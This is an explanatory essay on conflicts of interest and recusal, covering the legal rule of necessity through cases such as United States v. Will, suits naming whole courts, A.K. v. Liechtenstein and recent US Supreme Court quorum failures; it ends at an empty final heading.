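# Conflicts of interest among reviewers, and who may decide when nobody available is free of one

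## What is a conflict of interest, and why keep conflicted people from deciding?

A person has a conflict of interest when something they stand to gain or lose could influence a judgement they have a duty to make well. Such conflicts arise for judges, civil servants, doctors, scientists who referee one another's work and engineers who test their own employer's product. In most institutions, the conflicted person steps aside, which lawyers call recusal, and somebody else decides. In a small specialism, or on a court where every member has the same stake, there may be nobody else, and the institution then has to choose between a conflicted decision-maker and no decision. Courts have faced that choice for centuries. It now arises in decisions about artificial intelligence too, because many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them.

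### Conflict, bias and appearance

The standard definition in medicine comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) separates a professional's primary interest, the purpose they are there to serve, from secondary interests, which are whatever else they might want. It defines a conflict as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) tightened this definition by requiring a reasonable belief, based on experience of similar cases, that the circumstances create a substantial risk of undue influence.

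Thompson considers secondary interests such as income, advancement and helping one's students legitimate and often desirable. He objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules mostly target money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and he does not claim that it corrupts more. Not every hard choice is a conflict of interest. A doctor who must either keep a contagious patient's secret or protect the people around that patient has two primary duties, and neither automatically takes priority. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) classifies this as a conflict of obligation.

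A conflict of interest differs from bias. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company has a conflict even if her ruling is flawless. If the shares did sway her, she has committed a further wrong, which Thompson would classify as something like negligence, abuse of power, misconduct or bribery. People who learn that they have a conflict often take this as an accusation of bias and reply that they would never let money affect their work. Thompson answers that conflict rules exist so that nobody has to investigate motives. Such an inquiry would intrude on private life and usually fail, since outsiders cannot reconstruct the many small considerations behind a professional decision, and decision-makers do not always know their own motives.

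Judging a reviewer's decision instead of her finances works when other people can check the decision in time. Often they can't, because patients and readers lack the knowledge, and experts may find the error only after it has done harm. The National Academies add that many decisions in research and medicine are close calls, with plausible reasons for each option. A reviewer can then lean towards the option that suits her and still justify it respectably, so reading her justification will not show that she did.

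A person appears biased when a reasonable outsider would suspect bias from the known facts, whether or not the suspicion is true. Many ethics codes tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, but Thompson thinks the codes should stop doing so. He argues that every conflict is already a matter of appearances, because people identify it from circumstances, without access to motives. A separate category of "perceived" conflicts suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody has given in to temptation. It also lets the suspicions of badly informed people count against proper conduct. American law nonetheless relies on appearances when it requires a federal judge to withdraw from any case in which her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Thompson also wants reasonable people to apply the rules using relevant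 public facts.

Some conflicts of interest are more serious than others. According to Thompson, the chance of undue influence rises with the size of the stake relative to normal income in the profession, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. Shares in a drug company are therefore less of a worry when a laboratory technician owns them than when the scientist who runs the trial does. The possible harm grows with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people affected, and shrinks if independent reviewers can correct the decision.

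### What people stand to gain

The clearest conflicts of interest involve money. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction under Ohio's prohibition law because the mayor who tried the defendant received part of the fine on top of his salary, so he earned more if he convicted.

A scientist's career can also create a conflict of interest, without any outside payment. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook*, a set of teaching materials on responsible research, describes non-financial conflicts as pervasive in academic life. A scientist who expects recognition from a successful trial has a reason to want it to succeed, even if she has no financial stake in the drug.

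One North Carolina lawsuit involved both a personal tie and an earlier public commitment. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, describes a motion to disqualify two justices of the state's supreme court from a case about amendments to the state constitution. According to the motion, one justice could not be impartial because his father was a named defendant. The other had helped propose the amendments as a legislator. Ruling against them would have meant rejecting her own past work, though she had no money at stake. The court let each justice either decide the disqualification question alone or refer it to the full court.

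The last kind of stake belongs to a person's institution, and the concept of a conflict of interest fits it less neatly. A judge may have to rule on the powers of the judiciary, but Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, points out in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the judge has only a fractional share in the benefit. He also discusses a 1995 case in which the US Attorney General could shield a federal employee from a lawsuit by certifying that the employee had been acting within the scope of the job. The Supreme Court saw the Attorney General as a judge in her own cause. Vermeule finds that strained, because the Attorney General would at most have been favouring other people who worked for the same government.

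Officials can apply the concept too broadly. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, which summarises a 2024 article by Thompson and Archon Fung, recounts how an education economist was barred from work on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, like tens of millions of other Americans. Her stake was real, but it hardly set her apart from the public she was meant to serve. The extreme case is a shared interest, meaning a stake that every possible decision-maker has, so excluding everyone who has it would leave nobody to decide.

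### No one should be judge in their own cause

The legal ban on deciding one's own case, known as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, appears in the law codes of the emperor Justinian. English lawyers treated it as a matter of plain reason. In the fifteenth century, Sir Thomas Littleton considered a manor whose lord, by custom, seized stray cattle and held them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord himself had set. Littleton observed that the lord could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of damage.

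The leading precedent is *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), which concerned a college of physicians with statutory power to punish unlicensed practice. Sir Edward Coke's court held that the college could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once. Coke also wrote that acts of Parliament against common right and reason were void, but English law did not adopt that view. Sir William Blackstone, writing shortly before the American Revolution, accepted that Parliament could make a man judge in his own cause if its words were clear enough. In the United States, *Tumey* ruled this out by making the right to an impartial judge part of the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts have also applied the ban strictly to panels. In 1845, as Orth recounts, the English Court of Queen's Bench held that one interested judge invalidates a decision even when a majority of disinterested judges supports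 it.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave two arguments for the maxim that nobody should judge his own cause, one from accuracy and one from fairness. The first is that everyone presumably acts for his own benefit, so a party to a dispute will tend to judge it wrongly. The second applies even if nobody is biased. Equity gives each party an equal benefit, so if one may judge, the other may too, and the quarrel continues. Hobbes then applied the reasoning to outsiders who would get more "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory. He said such a person has taken a bribe, though an unavoidable one, and nobody is obliged to trust him. Because Hobbes included honour and pleasure, the argument covers careers and friendships as well as money.

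Accuracy and fairness can favour different judges. If the only impartial judge available knows nothing about the subject, a conflicted expert may decide more accurately, because the expert is at least likely to understand the question. The losing side would still have the same complaint about fairness. Much of the disagreement over conflicted experts is about whether accuracy or fairness matters more for the decision at hand.

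James Madison gave the maxim its best-known American statement in *The Federalist 10* (1787), where he wrote that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity." Lawyers quote the line to support disqualification, but Madison was writing about legislation, where disqualification is impossible. A law on private debts sets creditors against debtors, and every legislator belongs to one group or the other. When a majority sets taxes, it saves whatever money it makes the minority pay instead. Yet the parties, he wrote, "are and must be themselves the judges", because there is no third group to decide for them. He concluded that the causes of faction cannot be removed and only its effects can be controlled. His remedy was a republic so large, with so many competing interests, that no single one would easily command a majority.

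Vermeule generalises the point and calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. In many jurisdictions legislators draw their own electoral districts and set their own salaries, and American judges rule on the constitutionality of laws about judicial pay. On his view, anyone who objects that an arrangement makes someone judge in their own cause must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more harm than good, for example by losing expertise. This seems right for institutional design, but it is less reassuring to the person who loses a particular decision, who can still appeal to Hobbes's second argument.

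### Roles and remedies

A person barred from deciding because of a conflict of interest can still advise or testify. A decision-maker casts a vote or signs an order, an adviser makes recommendations that someone else can refuse, and a witness supplies facts and answers questions but leaves the conclusion to others. Parties to a lawsuit routinely testify in modern courts, although nobody considers them impartial. Roman law was stricter, and a code older than Justinian's apparently derived the ban on judging one's own case from a ban on testifying in it. Thompson separates deciding from advising in medicine too, where a researcher who holds the patent on a drug might not be allowed to run its trial but could still advise on the dosage.

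Letting a conflicted person advise but not vote protects a decision better when the committee can test that person's reasoning. If the committee cannot follow the reasoning, it will probably adopt the adviser's conclusion, which means the adviser has in effect made the decision.

Institutions have five standard responses to a conflict, and they often combine several:

- Disclosure. The person reports the stake to an authority or to the people affected. Every other response depends on it, but it does little alone. Thompson warns that patients may have no way to interpret a disclosure and no alternative doctor, and that some become more trusting when they should be wary.
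- Divestment. The person gives up the stake, for instance by selling shares. This works for money. Nobody can sell a father or a past vote.
- Recusal. The person steps aside, or a rule or another body imposes the same result, which is then called disqualification.
- Waiver. An authority formally permits the conflicted person to take part, for stated reasons. The National Academies give the example of a medical centre that lets a patent-holding scientist help design an early trial because safe use of the invention may require it. They think such cases should be exceptional.
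- Replacement. A substitute takes over, meaning an unconflicted person or body with the power and the competence to decide.

### When there is nobody else

Recusal only removes a decision-maker. It produces a better decision if someone replaces that person, and people who write recusal rules tend to assume a substitute will be available.

On 19 May 2025, five of the nine US Supreme Court justices recused themselves from a petition by an author who had accused the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates, Oprah Winfrey and several companies of plagiarism, and had lost in the lower courts. Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025) explains that the remaining four were too few for a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, and that a statute then required the Court to affirm the ruling below. Fix the Court's *Multiple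 recusals finally in petition involving justices book publisher* (2025) says that four of the five probably withdrew because of book deals with Penguin Random House. The Court turns away most petitions, so the author may have lost little. Still, failing to decide is seldom neutral, because it benefits whoever prefers things as they are. Here, recusals that were probably meant to avoid favouring a publisher left in place a ruling that the companies had already won.

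The *New England Journal of Medicine* used to refuse editorials and review articles from authors with financial ties to the companies concerned. By 1994, the journal found it almost impossible to publish editorials on some subjects. In dermatology, for example, every possible author did research with company money, consulted for a company or owned shares in one (The Independent, *Subtle hand of interest*, 1994). The journal relaxed the rule in 2002. Its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, told reporters that in two years he had managed to commission and publish only one review article about a new drug (National Association of Science Writers, 2002). He explained that the investigators who develop new treatments do so partly with industry support and are "the ones who know about new stuff" (Los Angeles Times, *N.E. Journal of Medicine Eases Conflict Rules*).

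An institution that lets conflicted people decide risks a biased decision, like the lord's hundred pounds for a halfpenny of damage. If it excludes them, it risks a decision by people who do not know the subject, or no decision at all, which would leave doctors without a review of the new drug. A biased decision usually has a visible culprit and a victim who can complain. The harm from excluding people is easier to overlook, because those who would have gained from a good decision may never find out that they missed one. Judges could not overlook it when every member of the only court that could hear a case was a party to it. For that situation, common-law judges developed the rule of necessity, which allows a conflicted decision-maker to act when the matter could not otherwise be decided.

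## What does the rule of necessity allow?

In the leading modern case on the rule of necessity, *United States v. Will*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1980) had to decide whether Congress had violated the Constitution by cancelling pay rises for federal judges. The Compensation Clause in Article III forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. Every judge who could have heard the case, including all nine justices, had a financial interest in the outcome.

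### The lawsuit over judges' pay

In 1975, Congress gave senior officials in all three branches of government the same annual cost-of-living rise as ordinary federal employees. The rise took effect automatically each October. But in each year from 1976 to 1979, Congress passed a statute that blocked or reduced it for the senior officials, including judges.

Thirteen federal trial judges sued the United States in February 1978 on behalf of all the judges affected by the first two statutes. In October 1979, the thirteen and one other judge sued again over the other two statutes. The trial court in Illinois assigned the first suit to a new judge who had taken office too late to have a claim for either year in dispute. That judge later took the second suit too, and ruled for the judges on all four years. The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

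Section 455 of title 28, a federal law, requires judges to withdraw when their impartiality might reasonably be questioned, or when they are a party or have a financial interest in the subject matter. It seemed to rule out every judge. The government conceded that section 455 did not apply, so neither side wanted the justices to withdraw. The Court examined the question anyway because it considered the matter too sensitive to settle by agreement.

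The Supreme Court first looked for a substitute. When a trial judge withdraws, the court normally gives the case to another judge. The Supreme Court itself needs six members for a quorum. If fewer than six can sit, the Chief Justice may send an appeal of this kind to a federal appeals court, and may bring in judges from other parts of the country to hear it. But all of these procedures give the case to other federal judges, and every federal judge had an interest in the outcome. The Court counted even the new trial judge in Illinois as interested.

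The Court then asked whether Congress had meant section 455 to apply when no substitute existed. The congressional committees had written in their reports on the law that a disqualified judge should "let another judge preside over the case", so they assumed another judge would be available. The rule of necessity had also survived a disqualification law that Congress passed in 1911. Finally, the Court reasoned that section 455 exists to give people a fair court, and that disqualifying every judge would leave some people with no court at all. The justices concluded that Congress had not intended to abolish the rule, and went on to decide the case.

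### Two years won and two lost

The Compensation Clause forbids only cuts, so the Court had to decide when a promised rise becomes part of a judge's salary. The trial court had said this happens as soon as Congress adopts the formula for annual rises, but the Supreme Court held that a rise counts only once it takes effect. The outcome for each year therefore depended on when the President signed the statute.

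| Year | Rise due | President signed the statute | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% on 1 October 1976 | 1 October 1976, during the day | Judges |
| 2 | 7.1% on 1 October 1977 | 11 July 1977 | Government |
| 3 | 5.5% on 1 October 1978 | 30 September 1978 | Government |
| 4 | 12.9% on 1 October 1979 | 12 October 1979 | Judges |

The first year was the hardest to decide because the rise took effect at the start of 1 October and the President signed the statute later that day. The government cited an old convention that the law ignores fractions of a day, which would have made the two events simultaneous. The Court refused to apply it, relying on nineteenth-century decisions that had considered the exact time when somebody's rights depended on it. The government also argued that the freeze was lawful because it covered other officials too. The Court replied that the Constitution makes no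 exception for pay cuts that treat everyone alike.

In the fourth year, the judges argued that the statute did not apply to them because it mentioned only "executive employees". The Court rejected that argument but still held that Congress had acted too late to take away their rise.

These rulings cost the justices money. An associate justice earned $72,000 from March 1977, so the cancelled 7.1% rise would have added about $5,100 a year. The judges' win on the first year covered only five months, because a separate pay rise in March 1977 more than made up for the one Congress had blocked.

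A split result does not prove that the justices were impartial, since a biased court might also give up its weaker claims. A sceptic could point to the first year, when the Court declined to follow a convention that would have helped the government. But the justices applied the same test to all four years, and anyone can check it against the calendar. They also overturned half of a complete victory that the judges had already won. All eight justices who took part agreed. The ninth, Harry Blackmun, did not participate, and the opinion gives no reason.

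### Where the rule came from

The Court traced the rule to an English case of 1430, which it said allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge a case to which he was a party because the law had no procedure for appointing anyone else. According to a legal digest of 1668, if someone sues all the judges of a court in that court, "by necessity they shall be their own Judges".

The Oxford case belongs partly to the history of royal privileges. The legal historian D. E. C. Yale notes in *Iudex in Propria Causa* (1974) that the chancellor was making a claim on behalf of his university. Medieval kings granted some abbeys, towns and other bodies the right to try cases in their own courts. By the fifteenth century, such a grant usually covered disputes involving its holder only if the king had expressly included them.

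Yale also found that an English judge was not entitled to try his own case just because no other judge was available. In 1698, Chief Justice Holt recalled that a mayor of Hereford had been "laid by the heels" (locked up) for judging a property dispute in which he had a stake. The town's charter had made the mayor its only judge. This is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's description of the rule as well settled at common law. By the nineteenth century, however, English lawyers traced the rule to 1430, and American courts cite *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852) for that history.

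The American record is more consistent. In 1822, James Kent, head of New York's court of chancery, kept a case in which his brother-in-law was a party because state law provided no substitute for him. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 1870 that a judge with an interest must hear the case if nobody can replace him, "however disagreeable it may be". The English jurist Frederick Pollock likewise wrote that such a judge "not only may but must" take part. On this view, necessity gives the judge a duty to decide as well as permission.

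The closest precedent for *Will* was *Evans v. Gore* (1920), in which one federal judge sued over his own pay. The justices were not parties, but they knew the ruling could affect their salaries. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Will*, the earlier justices regretted having to decide the question but said they could not refuse, because the judge had no other court to appeal to. They did not name the rule of necessity.

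The justices did not always favour judges in such cases. In 1939, they held that federal judges must pay income tax like everyone else, which undermined the reasoning in *Evans*. They did not question the Court's decision to hear *Evans*.

### Suing every judge

Judges also rely on the rule when somebody sues every member of a court. Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and a person who sues every judge in a circuit can argue that none of them may hear the case.

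In *Tapia-Ortiz v. Winter* (1999), one such plaintiff, a federal prisoner, accused twenty Second Circuit judges, along with staff lawyers, a trial judge and a prosecutor, of conspiring to obstruct justice. He wanted every judge in the circuit to withdraw from his claims. One judge had joined the court since he filed the complaint but could not hear the appeal alone, because a panel needs three. Judges he had sued therefore heard the appeal, and they ruled against him. They acknowledged that another circuit could have supplied a neutral panel, but said they did not have to transfer the case when he had named every judge indiscriminately, including those who had played no part in his appeals.

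In the Ninth Circuit's *Ignacio v. Armstrong* (2006), a California state court had denied Tevis Ignacio access to his son and restricted his right to file lawsuits because he kept filing frivolous papers. After losing in the federal courts too, he sued the Ninth Circuit's judges, alleging that they had conspired to dismiss his cases. The chief judge, whom he had also sued personally, sat on the panel that heard his appeal. The panel refused to bring in judges from other circuits because that would have amounted to transferring the case. It reasoned that if suing the whole court produced a transfer, other litigants would do the same until they got different judges.

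The Ninth Circuit drew on two similar decisions from 2000. The Tenth Circuit had warned against letting litigants veto judges or obtain the judge they wanted, so it applied the rule to a litigant's later appeals as well, even if those appeals did not name the judges. The Eleventh Circuit more cautiously held that the rule covered "at least" judges who had not taken part in the plaintiff's earlier appeals. This resembles the choice of a new judge in *Will*. A court can still look for those with the smallest conflict even if everyone has one.

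In *Glick v. Edwards* (2015), the Ninth Circuit extended the rule to trial judges. The plaintiff had sued the federal trial court in Montana and all its judges, and two judges who had handled his earlier case kept the new one. Willamette Law Online's *Glick v Edwards* (2015) reports his argument that the Chief Justice should have appointed a panel of three to replace them. The appeals court disagreed and held, according to Justia's *Glick v. Edwards* (2015), that a judge may hear a case in which the plaintiff has sued every judge in the district. Judge Carlos Bea's opinion, quoted by Courthouse News, refers back to the Oxford case and observes that "judges are not saints". A jury, not the judges, decided one claim, finding for the police officer accused of retaliation.

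Courts still use the rule this way. In 2022, the Second Circuit applied it in *Humphrey v. IRS* to a complaint against "Justice of the Second Circuit", which the judges took to mean all of them.

Unlike in *Will*, where no federal judge was neutral, neutral judges from elsewhere could have heard these cases. The courts kept the cases because a transfer would have rewarded the tactic. They were protecting the process for assigning judges, and "necessity" is a poor description of that purpose.

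Courts do sometimes bring in outside judges. The law firm Wiggin (2019) describes the prosecution of a man who had tried to bomb the federal courthouse in Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, which sits there, ordered the trial judge to withdraw and then removed all of its own judges from the case. A judge from New York conducted the trial, and judges from the Sixth Circuit heard the appeal. This defendant had also caused the conflict, but not by filing a complaint, a tactic anybody could copy.

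Outside judges help less when the whole judiciary has the same interest. Wiggin's other example is a lawsuit against the Fourth Circuit's chief judge over the system for paying public defenders. James Loken, chief judge of the Eighth Circuit, came in to hear it. The plaintiffs asked him to withdraw as well, because he had an institutional interest in upholding the system. Loken relied on the rule of necessity, since every federal judge had that interest.

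The complaint in *Tapia-Ortiz* gave no specific facts to support a conspiracy. Ignacio wanted federal judges to undo state-court rulings that they had no authority to review. Outsiders can check both points without trusting the judges' motives, which helps answer the fair worry that judges will call an accusation of misconduct frivolous because they are the defendants. A detailed and plausible accusation against an entire court would test the rule harder, and none of these judges thought they were facing one.

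### Is a biased hearing better than none?

The Supreme Court's main justification in *Will* was that people are entitled to have a court hear their claims. Vermeule replies that a case that no one can hear impartially should perhaps go unheard. In his view, judges who sue over their own pay are asking for a court biased in their favour, and he sees no clear reason to give them one. They could rely instead on whatever protection they can get through politics.

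The facts of *Will* show two problems with this proposal. One is that the winner would depend on which court refused the case. If the trial court had refused it, all four statutes would have stood, including the two that the Supreme Court found unconstitutional. If only the Supreme Court had refused, the trial court's ruling would presumably have remained in force, so the government would have lost its appeal without a hearing and the judges would have kept all four rises. Vermeule's proposal therefore makes sense only if judges refuse such cases from the beginning.

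The other problem is that Congress had already left the question to the courts. Several members warned in 1979 that taking back a pay rise judges were already receiving might be unconstitutional. The chairman of the House Appropriations Committee answered that "the courts will have to make a final determination", and Congress passed the statute anyway. The political process did not protect the judges that year, and a court that refused the case would have returned the question to a Congress that expected the courts to decide it.

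The Court also argued that the public needed an answer. Congress had blocked judges' pay rises four years in a row and could easily do so again. In *Will*, the Court gave both sides a clear rule that Congress may cancel a future rise if it acts before the rise takes effect. A clear answer is of little use if it is badly biased, but this one gave Congress a simple way to freeze judges' pay in later years, which a court bent on enriching its members would have avoided.

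Another justification is that judges have a duty to decide the cases before them. The Court cited Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1821 that judges have no more right to refuse jurisdiction they have than to take jurisdiction they lack. Vermeule calls this a "phantom duty", because federal judges regularly decline cases under doctrines that let them abstain. He is right that the duty is not absolute, but judges may still have a narrower duty not to turn a case away merely because they all share an interest in it. The reason for that narrower duty is that the parties would otherwise have no court, so the argument from duty adds little to the argument about access to a court.

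Vermeule thinks the independence of the courts is a better justification. If Congress could cut judges' pay and no judge could hear a challenge, it could punish judges for unwelcome rulings. The framers of the Constitution knew this danger. The Declaration of Independence had complained that the king controlled colonial judges' jobs and salaries, and Alexander Hamilton later warned that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". On this argument, the public accepts some risk that judges will favour themselves in exchange for courts that Congress cannot intimidate. Vermeule does not fully endorse the argument, calling it a "happy view" on which whatever is good for judges' salaries is good for the country.

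Judicial independence better explains why the Court heard *Will* than how it ruled. Congress had also frozen the pay of its own members and of senior executive officials, so the statutes do not look like revenge on the courts. But judges need to be able to hear such challenges before anyone attempts revenge. Independence is also a reason for the Court, rather than Congress, to decide. Congress had passed the statutes, so it would have been judging its own cause if it had the last word on whether they were constitutional.

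The independence argument does not justify every use of the rule. Nobody was threatening Chancellor Kent's salary when he heard his brother-in-law's case, so he needed the simpler justification that the parties had nowhere else to go.

Vermeule's proposal to leave cases unheard works worst when someone sues every judge. New York Courts' *Opinion 91-130*, from the state's judicial ethics committee, concerned a judge who was presiding over a case when the defendant sued almost every judge in the state. If the lawsuit had disqualified them all, the defendant could have stopped the original case just by filing a complaint. The committee let the judge continue, provided the judge felt able to be impartial.

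## Where does the rule of necessity stop?

The New York committee's condition is one of several that courts and lawmakers attach to the rule of necessity. They also ask whether somebody else could decide, how much the conflicted person must do, what kind of stake that person has, and whether a conflicted decision would do more harm than no decision. The U.S. Constitution also requires American judges to meet a minimum standard of impartiality.

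### How hard to look for a substitute

A court can rely on necessity only when no substitute judge is available, so whether the rule applies can depend on how hard the court looks for one. In 1925, every justice of the Texas Supreme Court belonged to a fraternal society that was suing in a case before them. They all withdrew, and the governor used his statutory power to appoint a special supreme court of three women, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana recounts.

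Sometimes the official who could appoint a substitute refuses. In a 1978 case, the entire Delaware Supreme Court had a conflict. The governor could have commissioned temporary judges but preferred to ask the legislature for a solution. The justices waited, but set a date on which they would hear the case themselves if nobody had found a solution by then. This gave the governor and the legislature time to act without letting the governor's refusal deprive the parties of a court.

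New Hampshire's supreme court handled the search for substitute judges less well. It had ordered the first steps towards dismissing the state's court stenographers, who then challenged the order in the same court. The justices unanimously agreed to step aside if substitute judges were available. Abramson (2017), in *What Every Judge Should Know About the Appearance of Impartiality*, asks why they did not find that out first. The question is fair, but the condition was sensible because an unconditional recusal could have left the stenographers with no court to hear their challenge.

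A substitute also needs legal power to decide. In a 1991 case about a mail bomber who had killed a federal appeals judge, all the judges of the victim's court withdrew, and so did the judges of the federal trial courts concerned in Georgia. A judge from elsewhere took over, but the defence wanted every federal judge disqualified and suggested that the Senate Judiciary Committee appoint an independent judicial officer. The visiting judge relied on the rule of necessity and stayed on the case. The defence had not really offered a substitute, because a Senate committee cannot make anyone a federal judge.

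### A small country's court

American appeals courts will not bring in outside judges when a litigant sues a whole court indiscriminately. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a country has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, looks more closely at what the litigant alleged. Its leading decision on this point for small countries is *A.K. v. Liechtenstein* (2015).

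A.K., a German national, was in a dispute with F.H. over 75% of the shares in two Liechtenstein companies. F.H.'s brother was vice-president of Liechtenstein's Constitutional Court. The brother did not sit in the case, but A.K. challenged all five judges who did, partly because they worked with the brother. A.K. also had separate complaints about each judge. For example, one sat on the supervisory board of a state-owned company, and another was the law partner of a lawyer whom A.K. was suing over an inheritance.

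The five judges ruled on the challenges one at a time. Each judge stayed out of the decision on their own challenge, leaving it to the other four, whom A.K. had also challenged. They rejected every challenge. Liechtenstein's government conceded that this breached the principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause. It argued that the breach was justified because no higher court could have decided, substitutes would have caused delay, and a small country has a limited number of officials.

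The European Court agreed that very strict standards could unduly hamper justice in small jurisdictions. It also found that none of A.K.'s reasons justified doubts about the judges. Liechtenstein still lost because of the procedure used to decide A.K.'s complaints. Some of them applied to several judges at once, so a judge who rejected such a complaint against a colleague was in effect rejecting the same complaint against themselves. Liechtenstein could have used the Constitutional Court's five substitute judges instead, and the law allowed further appointments for a single case if some of those had to withdraw too.

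The European Court had accepted much the same procedure in *Debled v. Belgium* (1994). The applicant had challenged his judges on vague and almost identical grounds, and excluding them all would have paralysed the system. In *A.K.*, the court repeated that a challenge to every judge can be a sign of abuse. But A.K.'s reasons were specific, and the Liechtenstein judges had answered them in detail without calling them abusive. Considering the reasons for a challenge seems better than treating every challenge to a whole court as a tactic, because the applicant may have a real complaint.

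A small population has fewer substitutes and more slight connections that nobody could sensibly treat as conflicts. Abramson describes an Alaska judge who kept a sexual assault case even though the victim's sister was his neighbour and her oldest child babysat for his children. The judge wrote that colleagues in small communities "face this decision every day." An appeals court found no appearance of partiality, so he did not need the rule of necessity.

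### When the law lets a case end

A legislature can also decide in advance what happens if too few people can take part, as Congress did for the U.S. Supreme Court. Section 1 of title 28 sets a quorum of six justices, and section 2109 provides for cases in which too few are qualified to sit.

The procedure depends on how the case reached the Supreme Court. If it came on direct appeal from a trial court, as *Will* did, the Chief Justice may send it to the regional appeals court. Either the full court or its three most senior judges able to sit will then decide it, and under the U.S. Code's *Quorum of Supreme Court justices absent*, their decision is final.

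Most cases reach the justices after an appeals court has ruled. If the qualified justices believe that the Court cannot hear such a case by the end of its next term, they must affirm the ruling below. The affirmance has the same effect as a tied vote, so the winner keeps the judgment but the decision sets no precedent.

The Court did this in *Baker v. Coates*, a 2025 plagiarism case. Five justices withdrew, four of them probably because they had book deals with Penguin Random House, whose German parent company, Bertelsmann, was a party. The order, which Fix the Court reproduces, cites both statutes but gives no reason for any of the recusals. Fix the Court could not explain the fifth recusal, Samuel Alito's.

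On 19 October 2026, the same four justices withdrew from *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*, again leaving the Court one short of a quorum. American copyright law lets songwriters take back their rights after several decades, and the question was whether they recover them worldwide or only in the United States. An appeals court had ruled for worldwide rights, in favor of Cyril Vetter, who co-wrote "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)" in 1962. BMG, a music company that Bertelsmann also owns, had asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case After Four Justices With Book Deals Recuse*, points out that the ruling stands without the justices having agreed with it.

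The law professor Steve Vladeck argues in *Bonus 258* that Bertelsmann now has "an effective exemption from Supreme Court review" in many of its cases. The exemption helped the company in *Baker*, where it kept its victory in the lower courts, but hurt it in *Vetter*, where its subsidiary had lost and could not appeal. The quorum rule favours whoever won in the appeals court.

The justices could have relied on necessity in both cases, but the argument would have been weak because appeals judges with no conflicting book deals had already heard the parties. In *Will*, by contrast, every other federal judge had the same interest as the justices. In *Vetter*, the country went without a single answer to a question that publishers, film companies and record companies had all asked the Court to decide.

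In KJZZ's *Supreme Court recusals stop music case in its tracks, strike warning note* (2026), the legal ethics expert Renee Knake Jefferson suggests that justices put their advances and royalties into accounts they cannot touch until retirement. But a justice would presumably still own the money and benefit if the publisher did well. Justices would do more to protect the quorum by choosing different publishers.

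### One sentence in the justices' code

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Code of Conduct for Justices* (2023) covers the rule of necessity in a single sentence: "The rule of necessity may override the rule of disqualification." The code does not define the rule or require a justice to show that nobody else could decide. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls the clause an "undefined exception" that tilts the decision against disqualification.

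The justices explain in their commentary that they treat recusal differently from how other judges do because a lower court can replace an absent judge, but nobody can stand in for a justice. When one of the nine is recused, someone who wants the Court to reverse a ruling still needs five votes, so the absence works like a vote against them. A recusal also makes it harder to get a case heard, because the petitioner still needs four justices to agree to take it and has only eight to persuade. Eight justices can also split evenly, which leaves no national ruling.

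In an article on SCOTUSblog, a critic of the code replies that none of this is necessity, since the law already provides for tied votes. The critic also warns that the deciding vote in a 5–4 case could come from a justice whom the same statute would disqualify on any lower court. The reply is convincing because the commentary shows that recusals have drawbacks, whereas in *Will* the parties would have had no court at all.

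Some justices have treated the drawbacks of withdrawing as a reason to stay, even without calling it necessity. In 1972, William Rehnquist refused to withdraw from a case about a domestic surveillance programme that he had discussed before Congress as a Justice Department witness. He relied on the "duty to sit", a judge's duty to hear every case unless a ground for disqualification exists, and thought it applied whenever disqualification was "fairly debatable." Congress tried to abolish this version of the duty in 1974, according to Wiggin and Dana. Antonin Scalia still reasoned similarly in 2004, when he stayed in a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had gone hunting. The 2023 code restates an "obligation to sit unless disqualified."

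*Baker* and *Vetter* are some evidence that the justices read the necessity clause narrowly. They did not use it even though they lacked a quorum, which gave them a better excuse than they would have with eight justices. But each justice decides alone whether to withdraw and need not explain a decision to stay, so outsiders might not know if a justice had relied on the clause.

The 2026 changes did not alter the clause. In February, the Court announced software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with a list of each justice's connections (Sneed, 2026, *Supreme Court adopts automated recusal software to avoid ethics conflicts*). Lower courts had used similar software since 2007. From 16 March, lawyers also had to supply the stock ticker symbols of publicly traded companies in their cases. Justices had withdrawn more than 30 times between October and the announcement (Freeman,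 2026, *Supreme Court Adopts Ethics Software for Justices*). Better software will probably find more conflicts, but it cannot provide replacements for justices who withdraw.

A bill before Congress would create an ethics investigator and require Supreme Court justices to publish their reasons for withdrawing from cases, according to Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy Reintroduces Bill Requiring Supreme Court to Follow Code of Ethics* (2026). That requirement would have explained Alito's withdrawal. It would not cover a justice's reasons for staying in a case, which matter more for the rule of necessity.

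### No more than necessary

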